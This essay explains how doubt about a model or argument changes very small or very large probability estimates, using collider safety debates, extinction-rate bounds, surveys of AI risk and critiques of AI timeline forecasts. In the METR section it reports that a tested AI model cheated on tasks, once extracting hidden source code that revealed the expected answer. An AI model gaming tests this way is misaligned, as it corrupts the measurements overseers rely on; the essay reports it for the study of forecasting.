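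Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but the survey can't show whether the unfamiliarity came first. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. When he gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about dangerous technology, their opinions hardly changed. One short passage can teach only a little, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

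The percentages in Field's survey are poor estimates of what AI experts in general believe. Only about 10 per cent of the people he contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme he took part in.

The two clusters nevertheless help explain why the tournament's participants disagreed despite sharing so much evidence. Someone who regards AI as a tool will use earlier technologies as the reference class, while someone who regards it as an agent will use animals that met a more intelligent species. Evidence such as a higher score on a programming test is consistent with both views.

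## What does a tiny probability mean if the argument for it may be wrong?

Experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI partly because they have no agreed model for calculating it. For some other hazards, scientists do have a model, and they calculate that the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion or less. But if even one scientific argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, a reader has little reason to accept one in a billion without allowing for that chance of error.

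### What the report leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The reader wants P(X), the probability of X, but the report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of X given A. The laws of probability connect the two:

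P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers a catastrophe that happens even though the argument is sound, and the second covers one that happens when the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 too. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 10⁻⁹ to her probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Her total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

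Her estimate would still be about one in a million if the scientists refined their calculation until it gave 10⁻¹⁵, or even proved from their assumptions that the catastrophe was impossible. She could lower it only if she had a better reason to trust the argument, or a better reason to expect safety even if the argument is wrong.

The same doubt would lower a reported probability of 10 per cent by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Larger doubts can matter for estimates of that size, but they need other methods. The original doubt also matters little when the stakes are small. For example, an extra one in a million chance of a house fire doesn't need investigating, but the same chance of a billion deaths does.

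Ord and colleagues support 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the chance of a serious flaw by citing the share of biomedical papers that journals retract. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. The comparison is rough because journals retract some papers for misconduct, physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a paper's conclusion can survive a mistake. Still, a reader who puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a billion would need extraordinary evidence.

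### Theories, models and calculations

Risk analysts usually distinguish model uncertainty from doubt about the values that go into a model. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, since it leaves out simple mistakes in the working and failures of the science behind the model. They divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model by choosing which planets to include and estimating the positions and speeds of the bodies, and then computes their paths. The argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the purpose:

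P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If these probabilities were 0.999, 0.99 and 0.99, the argument would have about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed.

In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. The accepted figure is now about 4.5 billion, more than a hundred times higher. The error was in the theory, which left out radioactive decay, a source of heat inside the Earth that no physicist of his time knew about.

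The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how a model can fail even when the theory is adequate. Its designers at Los Alamos were leading physicists who knew that a mistake could kill people. They expected an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT, but the yield was 15 million. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached some of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

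Calculations go wrong more often. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of error for each simple calculation.

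### Thirty steps to a strangelet

Physicists had to estimate a very small probability of this kind before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The collider smashes gold nuclei together, and some people feared that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. Theorists expected any stable strangelet to have a positive charge, which would make it harmless, but a negatively charged one might absorb one nucleus after another until it consumed the Earth.

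In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) tried to put an upper limit on the risk without relying on that expectation. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet from such a collision would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave one almost at rest. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and would later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Assuming that strangelets had raised this rate by no more than half, Dar and colleagues put the chance of a dangerous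 strangelet below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the annual risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found a gap in this argument almost at once. They explain in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that the limit fails if a strangelet lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decays before it can reach a star. Such a strangelet could be dangerous at Brookhaven without affecting the number of supernovae.

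The limit was also easy to misread. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that it is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true risk may well be zero. But Dar and colleagues had concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over that time, their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1, which is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most a one in a million annual risk of killing about five people. He argues that, by the same standard, the risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

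### The flaw and its repair

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified another weakness in arguments of this kind in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. The Earth's long survival is poor evidence that planets are safe, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if cosmic accidents destroyed nearly all planets, the inhabitants of the remaining few would still see billions of years without such a catastrophe in their own planet's past. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

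The weakness had little effect on the strangelet bound, because that bound relies on distant stars that could have exploded without killing anyone here. It mattered most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical accident in which a collision shifts empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive to report it.

Tegmark and Bostrom argued instead that if such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that natural catastrophes sterilize a habitable planet less than once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to trigger a disaster, which put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

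Ord and colleagues present this as a flaw that experts missed and others later repaired, but they warn that the repair could also be flawed. Kent had already claimed that the repair was flawed. His reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, argues that if catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, planets that formed late are as likely to survive a given period as planets that formed early. We could then infer nothing about the rate from the Earth's late formation. This objection seems weaker for vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming later in the same region. But Kent also disputes the factor of a thousand, which falls to ten on the most cautious assumptions. That change alone would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

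### The Large Hadron Collider and independent arguments

The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues asked how small the missing probabilities would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. The world then had 6.5 billion people, so the probability of destroying it could be at most 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then:

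P(X | not A) ≤ (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.15 per cent

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the limit would be 0.015 per cent. "Probing the Improbable" called it overconfident to assume such low figures without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing safety report on the Large Hadron Collider should not be the last word. CERN started the collider in 2008.

However, they praised how the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had built their case that year. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any black hole made at the LHC would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. If this was wrong, a black hole would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth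 than the Earth has left, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers observe. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used the same layered reasoning and found "no conceivable danger".

A second argument reduces the doubt because the conclusion loses its support only if both arguments fail. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if one in ten of those flaws lies in an assumption that the two arguments share, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Kent warned of this problem in the RHIC case, because physicists needed theoretical assumptions even to derive limits from the Moon and the stars.

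People can share mistakes too. Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that all five members of the LHC safety group came from CERN's own theory division. He also says the case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report relied on black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation, and a year later a pioneer of that theory questioned it. According to Johnson, CERN then stopped relying on it. In the 2008 review, black holes were still expected to evaporate, but the conclusion no longer depended on it.

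This history shows that confident safety arguments in physics do fail, as Ord and colleagues claim. But each time, physicists found other reasons to expect safety, so the failure of one argument did not make disaster likely. To reduce shared errors, Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to prove the danger while a "blue team" attempts a neutral assessment.

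### Three objections to the method

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a probability, depending on the figure the argument gives. P(X) is a weighted average of P(X | A) and P(X | not A), so it always lies between them. Doubt therefore tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher, and to lower an estimate near certainty. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge is 99.9999 per cent certain to stand. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a flawed analysis would leave a 90 per cent chance that the bridge stands, the probability that it stands falls to about 99.99 per cent and the probability of collapse rises about a hundredfold.

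Another objection is that the method forbids everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, but someone has to judge which mechanisms are plausible. A physicist who thinks dangerous strangelets are absurd could say the same about RHIC, and add that its discoveries might one day save many lives. However, people have described step by step how a strangelet could consume the Earth, and nobody has done this for a pencil. That is a good reason to investigate strangelets, but it doesn't provide a probability.

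The method also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should accept the reported 10⁻⁹, and a 10 per cent chance that their estimate of 10⁻⁶ is right. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the reported figure. This addresses doubts about whether to use the formula at all, but not doubts about the numbers that go into it.

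### The probability with no model behind it

The hardest number to justify is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Forecasters can call it a fallback estimate, since they would use it if their main model turned out to be wrong. The table shows how much the overall probability of catastrophe depends on it when the report's estimate is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000.

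| Fallback estimate | Overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is wrong. Retracted papers give some guidance about how often arguments fail, but not about how often a catastrophe follows. Knight's objection therefore applies to this estimate. The scientists calculated the first probability from tested physics, but the reader then adds a second one that she cannot justify in the same way and that largely determines the result.

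The atomic bomb project produced an early figure of this sort. Before the first test, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their analysis gave convincing reasons why it could not, but mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for this number in the analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

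A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions that would undermine the cosmic-ray limits on the risk from RHIC do not make the collider more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. A reader who learns of an arithmetic error in the supernova argument should fall back on whatever else she knows. According to the review by Jaffe and colleagues, disaster requires that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough, that they be negatively charged, and that the collisions produce them. If she gave each condition a 1 in 100 chance, assuming the earlier ones held, her fallback estimate would be 10⁻⁸, far below the 0.15 per cent in the LHC calculation.

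She should be less reassured if the flaw lies in the theory of nuclear matter, because then her reasons for doubting all four conditions might fail together. The division into theory, model and calculation is useful here, although Ord and colleagues use it only to estimate the chance of a flaw. Suppose she gives a slip in calculation a probability of 10⁻³, with a fallback estimate of 10⁻⁸. She gives a failure of theory a probability of 10⁻⁵, with a fallback estimate of 10⁻³. The slip adds 10⁻¹¹ to the reported 10⁻⁹, and the failure of theory adds 10⁻⁸. The total is about 1 in 90 million, which is eleven times the reported risk but about a ninetieth of the one in a million in the original example. Nearly all of it comes from the rarer kind of failure. These figures are invented as well, but she can defend or correct each one separately.

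### When survival sets a limit

For natural hazards, the past can limit the fallback estimate without any model of the particular danger. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual rate of extinction from natural causes is a constant *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is:

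P(survival for *t* years) = e^(−*μt*)

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses the length of time humanity has survived to limit the annual risk of natural extinction. At 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the paper rules out higher rates almost completely. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 1 in 10, so the paper classes higher rates as unlikely. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. The calculation covers asteroids, volcanoes, natural diseases and any natural danger nobody has thought of.

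They also tested whether a selection effect could have produced this record. If early humans became capable of science through a chance event that could happen at any time, the limits less than double. This is because, under a high extinction rate, the few species that survived to reach that point would mostly have reached it quickly and would look back on a short history. The limits fail only if science was very unlikely to arise in much less than 200,000 years, which they find implausible. The limits are also consistent with how long other human species, and mammal species generally, have lasted.

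Suppose an astronomer puts the annual risk of extinction from asteroids at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his argument is flawed. She can still put an upper limit on the risk if it is. If she takes 1 in 87,000 as the highest reasonable annual rate for all natural causes together, doubt about the argument can raise her estimate to at most about 1 in 9 million a year.

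Accelerator risks are harder to assess, because past survival is relevant only if equivalent collisions have already happened in nature. For RHIC, the relevance of natural collisions depended on how fast any strangelets would be moving. Natural collisions are also rarer at higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000 for heavy nuclei at the LHC, leaving an upper limit on the probability of disaster of about 1 in 10,000 a year. They noted that the margin would widen by eleven orders of magnitude if collisions between iron nuclei, which are much more common in cosmic rays, made strangelets as easily as those between lead nuclei. Each more powerful machine needs a new analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) have begun one in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven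 times the LHC's design energy.

A new machine's own record is much weaker evidence. The formula that gives 1 in 87,000 for 200,000 years gives about 9 per cent for twenty-five years, so twenty-five years without disaster would make only annual risks above that level unlikely. Even this limit doesn't account for the selection effect.

The record gives no such limit for dangers that people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. Some hazards are partly natural and partly human-made. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of a natural disease ending humanity above 1 in 1,000 has to explain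 how air travel and crowded cities have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous than they were for early humans. Engineered diseases and advanced AI have no earlier rate to start from, so a fallback estimate for them has to rest on judgment.

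## How can forecasters express doubt about their own models?

Doubt about an argument can multiply an estimate of one in a billion by a thousand, but it changes estimates in the middle of the scale much less. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 90 per cent chance that AI will surpass people at most kinds of work by 2050, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the model is adequate. She can apply the formula that Ord and colleagues used for safety reports, and average the model's figure with her fallback estimate:

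Overall probability = trust × model's estimate + (1 − trust) × fallback estimate

A forecaster can combine her model's estimate with a fallback estimate for the case where the model is wrong, weighting each by how much she trusts the model. Suppose the model gives a probability of 90 per cent and she has 70 per cent trust in it. If her fallback estimate is 10 per cent, her overall probability is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, the result is 78 per cent. The table also covers a model that gives a 1 per cent chance of some disaster, again with 70 per cent trust.

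| Model's estimate | Fallback 0% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 66% | 78% | 93% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 30.7% |

Doubt about a model moves the estimate towards the fallback, so people who agree about the model and its weaknesses can still reach different estimates if they disagree about the fallback. How much this matters depends on the model's figure. With 70 per cent trust in the model, the estimates in each row span 30 percentage points. In the first row, the event is more likely than not whatever the fallback. In the second row, the highest estimate is more than forty times the lowest, so a government would have to settle on a fallback before it could use the estimate.

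A forecaster can base her trust in a model on how well similar models have predicted events. Her fallback estimate, in case the model is wrong, can come from the frequency in a broad reference class or from people who used other methods. If those people relied on the same model, their agreement adds no evidence. The fallback should also reflect how the model is likely to fail. For example, if the model's weakest assumption is that computer chips will keep getting cheaper, she should lower her fallback, because rapid progress would be less likely if that assumption failed.

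A forecaster may also have several models. She might give 50 per cent weight to a model that yields a probability of 90 per cent and 30 per cent weight to one that yields 40 per cent. She keeps the remaining 20 per cent for the possibility that both models are wrong, in which case her fallback estimate is 20 per cent. Her overall probability is the weighted average, 61 per cent.

### Which number to report

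The forecaster in the first example could report 90 per cent, the figure from her model, or 66 per cent, which includes her doubts about it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that confusion between two such figures spoils many discussions of AI risk. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), he distinguishes "inside view norms", under which people report what their own model implies without adjusting for flaws they can't identify, from "Knightian norms", under which they adjust for them first. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate would put the chance of cooperation near zero under inside view norms, but perhaps at 10 to 30 per cent under Knightian norms.

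Ngo defends the adjustment by pointing out that people often ask the wrong question about the distant future. Someone who wondered two hundred years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have considered every science they knew of or could imagine without thinking of computer science. A question can also turn out to be ambiguous. Someone who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years probably hadn't considered whether digital people would count as human.

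He uses "Knightian" differently from Knight, because he thinks people can put a number on this kind of uncertainty. They can base that number on how long they have studied the subject and how many of their predictions have succeeded. They can't get it from the content of the model, which omits whatever they have failed to consider.

Listeners misunderstand a forecast when they assume the speaker is following the other convention. Ngo imagines someone who gives a 90 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The listener assumes the figure already allows for errors in the model, and replies that nobody can be so sure about something unprecedented. They end up arguing about how confident anyone can be, and the listener never hears why the speaker expects disaster. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. He advises speakers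 to describe their models instead, for instance by saying that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. If they give a number, they should say whether it includes doubts about the model.

For people who want to give numbers under Knightian norms, Ngo suggests dividing the estimate into true, false and Knightian parts. If a model gives a claim a 90 per cent probability and the forecaster has 70 per cent trust in the model, she would report 63 per cent true, 7 per cent false and 30 per cent Knightian. Ngo admits that people, including himself, often add the Knightian part to "false" when they think the burden of proof lies on "true". The forecaster would then say 63 per cent, or 93 per cent if she thought the burden lay on the other side. These are the two ends of the first row in the table, because a burden of proof in effect sets the fallback at 0 or 100 per cent. Ngo calls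 this practice unprincipled, and his three-part report avoids it, but someone who has to bet or spend money still has to divide the Knightian 30 per cent between true and false.

One reader of Ngo's essay replied that doubt about a pessimistic model reassures people only if the estimate they fall back on is reassuring. If the model and the fallback both give 90 per cent, the overall estimate stays at 90 per cent however little someone trusts the model. Another reader said that his inability to predict AI made him more pessimistic, because people will find it hard to control systems whose basic properties they can't foresee. Optimists more often fall back on the many past technologies that people learned to manage. Both sides can be equally humble about their models, so humility doesn't show which fallback is right.

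Ngo thinks these disagreements seldom affect what people should do, because nobody can plan for possibilities they can't conceive of. This is more plausible for a choice between two AI safety projects than for one between AI safety and malaria. Doubt alone can raise a donor's estimate of a danger from 1 to 3.7 per cent, and that might change which cause she supports.

His readers also suggested naming in advance the ways a model could fail. A forecaster might say that her estimate assumes AI systems will be cheap to run in large numbers, and describe what she would expect to see if they weren't. Ngo answered that such failures are still ordinary uncertainty. He meant cases where a central concept, such as an AI "bootstrapping" itself to greater ability, turns out not to be a useful way to describe events. A forecaster can therefore reduce the Knightian part of her uncertainty by listing possible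 failures, but she can't show that her list is complete.

### When a probability has a probability

Some people express doubt by assigning a probability to each of several possible probabilities. Suppose an engineer thinks an old dam has either a 1 per cent or a 19 per cent chance of failing in the next decade, depending on the quality of its concrete, and considers the two equally likely. A second engineer has inspected another dam and is sure that its chance is 10 per cent. For a single bet on whether a dam will fail, the two positions are equivalent, because the first engineer's two estimates average 10 per cent.

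In general, a distribution over probabilities collapses to its mean:

Probability of the event = sum over all possibilities of (probability of the possibility × probability of the event, given that possibility)

A ticket that pays $1 if the dam fails has an expected value of 10 cents in both cases, but many of Ellsberg's respondents would probably have preferred to bet on the second dam, where they knew the odds.

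The spread matters when the engineers can learn from new evidence. If both dams survive ten decades under the same conditions, the second engineer will still put the chance of failure in the next decade at 10 per cent. The first will be about 88 per cent confident that the concrete is good, and her estimate will fall to about 3 per cent.

For the same reason, research is worth more to the first engineer. Suppose a failure would cost $100 million and repairs that prevent it for a decade would cost $15 million. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected loss is $10 million, so neither engineer would repair her dam. But the first could test the concrete. There is a one-half chance that it is bad, in which case the expected loss would be $19 million and repairs would save $4 million. The test is therefore worth up to $2 million. The second engineer would learn nothing from such a test.

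The spread also changes the chance of surviving a risk that people face repeatedly. The second dam has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten decades (0.9¹⁰). The first has a 51 per cent chance, the average of 90 per cent if the concrete is good and 12 per cent if it is bad. The same arithmetic applies to extinction. Thorstad argued that high risks weaken the case for reducing them because they leave humanity with a short future. If the risk is certain to be 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries. If it is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent in every century, the expected number is about 52, nearly all of it from the chance that the risk is low.

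A distribution over probabilities is informative only if the forecaster says what it ranges over. Anyone could say the second dam has a 10 per cent chance of being certain to fail and a 90 per cent chance of being certain to survive. The mean is right, but the description suggests that someone could find out today which kind of dam it is. The first engineer's spread is useful because she attributes it to the concrete, which she can test.

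### Half the worlds below 3 per cent

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, shows how much can depend on the choice of average. Bates wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund connected to FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the probability of a catastrophe at 15 per cent if people build artificial general intelligence. Bates put it at 1.6 per cent, below the 3 per cent that the fund said it would regard as a major change.

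The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had divided a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI into six steps. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of these steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. When he combined their answers for each step and multiplied the six results, he got 18.7 per cent. When he asked the same people directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2 per cent.

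Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to estimate whether there are other civilizations in the universe. A computer picked one person's answer for the first step, perhaps another person's for the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of the runs, and 50 per cent or more in about 5 per cent of them.

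The results are lopsided because a low answer reduces the product more than a high answer can raise it. Four steps with a probability of 60 per cent each have a combined probability of 13 per cent. A fifth step of 10 per cent lowers this to 1.3 per cent, and a sixth step of 100 per cent leaves it there. When people disagree by a factor of ten or more about some steps, most combinations include at least one low answer.

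The median risk was just under 3 per cent, but the mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.7 per cent because a minority of high-risk worlds raised it. Bates instead calculated his headline figure of 1.6 per cent by converting each probability into odds, taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting the result back. For two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent, this method gives about 9 per cent, while the ordinary mean is 25 per cent.

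If the simulated worlds represent what might be true of our own world, only the ordinary mean gives the right price for a bet. In Bates's results, for example, there is a 7.6 per cent chance of being in a world where the risk is above 35 per cent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent, to the overall probability, already more than his headline figure.

Geometric means are easier to defend when they combine forecasts from different people, and Bates's results came from mixing people's answers. He said that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that the distribution mattered more than any single figure. He is right that the distribution contains more information, but a donor who wants to know how many lives she can expect to save needs the mean. From the median, she learns instead that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent.

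The simulation has little effect on the mean. Because the computer picked the answer for each step independently, the mean of the results must be close to the product of the mean answers, which is also about 9.7 per cent. (The earlier 18.7 per cent is higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each question by odds.) Picking answers independently also ignores that a person's answers tend to be correlated. Suppose one person gives 90 per cent to each of two steps and another gives 10 per cent to each. Their overall estimates are 81 per cent and 1 per cent, with a mean of 41 per cent, but mixing their answers at random gives a mean of only 25 per cent. Bates acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, and that he had tested only one model of how a catastrophe could happen. When he left out the most extreme answers, his headline figure rose to about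 7 per cent.

He advised spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, especially on whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. The dam example supports this in principle, but the survey measured how much people disagree, not whether research could resolve the disagreement. A respondent who says 50 per cent may think that containment will depend on luck, or that it will prove either very easy or nearly impossible. Her answer doesn't show which, and research would help very little in the first case but a great deal in the second.

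### Intervals that leave out the model

Forecasters usually show uncertainty with an interval, such as a range they think has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. The calculation assumes that their model is correct, so the interval can be much too narrow.

For example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June to measure its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported the results under three different rules for scoring such attempts.

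| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. It assumes that cheating should count as failure, so it doesn't include uncertainty about that rule. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the second interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

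METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, so it in effect set its main model aside and relied on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that the AI model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40" would not have known that METR needed a fallback.

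### The AI 2027 forecast

The same weakness affects forecasts based on METR's measurements. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group published it with a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizons, using the horizon for 80 per cent success. They ran many simulations with different values for most of the inputs and plotted the spread of dates.

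titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the spread was far too narrow. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. These periods add up to a finite total:

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

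The curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, wherever it starts. When a reader changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The original simulations varied many other inputs but fixed the reduction in time per doubling at 10 per cent, although it was one of the inputs that mattered most. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, the curve would take 90 months to reach an infinite horizon, and at 15 per cent it would take 30.

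The shape of the curve was also uncertain, so a wider range of inputs would not have solved the problem. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable values, and both fit about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. In six different stories about AI progress, all arguably consistent with the data, the superhuman coder arrived in anywhere from less than a year to about ten years, or never. Titotal endorsed none of them, and said that even the broad range the forecasters had published severely underestimated the uncertainty.

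Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, rejected most of titotal's criticisms but accepted a few. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), they agreed that many curves fit the data, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. After they addressed the problems that titotal and another critic had raised, and a few they had found themselves, the median date in the simpler version of their model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight.

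Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue that combining an imperfect model with intuition is a better way to make decisions than using intuition alone. In Lifland's example, someone has to decide whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal at first and pays off over a whole career. If she ignores AI because it is too speculative, she implicitly assumes that it won't transform her profession for a long time, whereas avoiding every expensive commitment because the future is uncertain assumes that it might do so soon.

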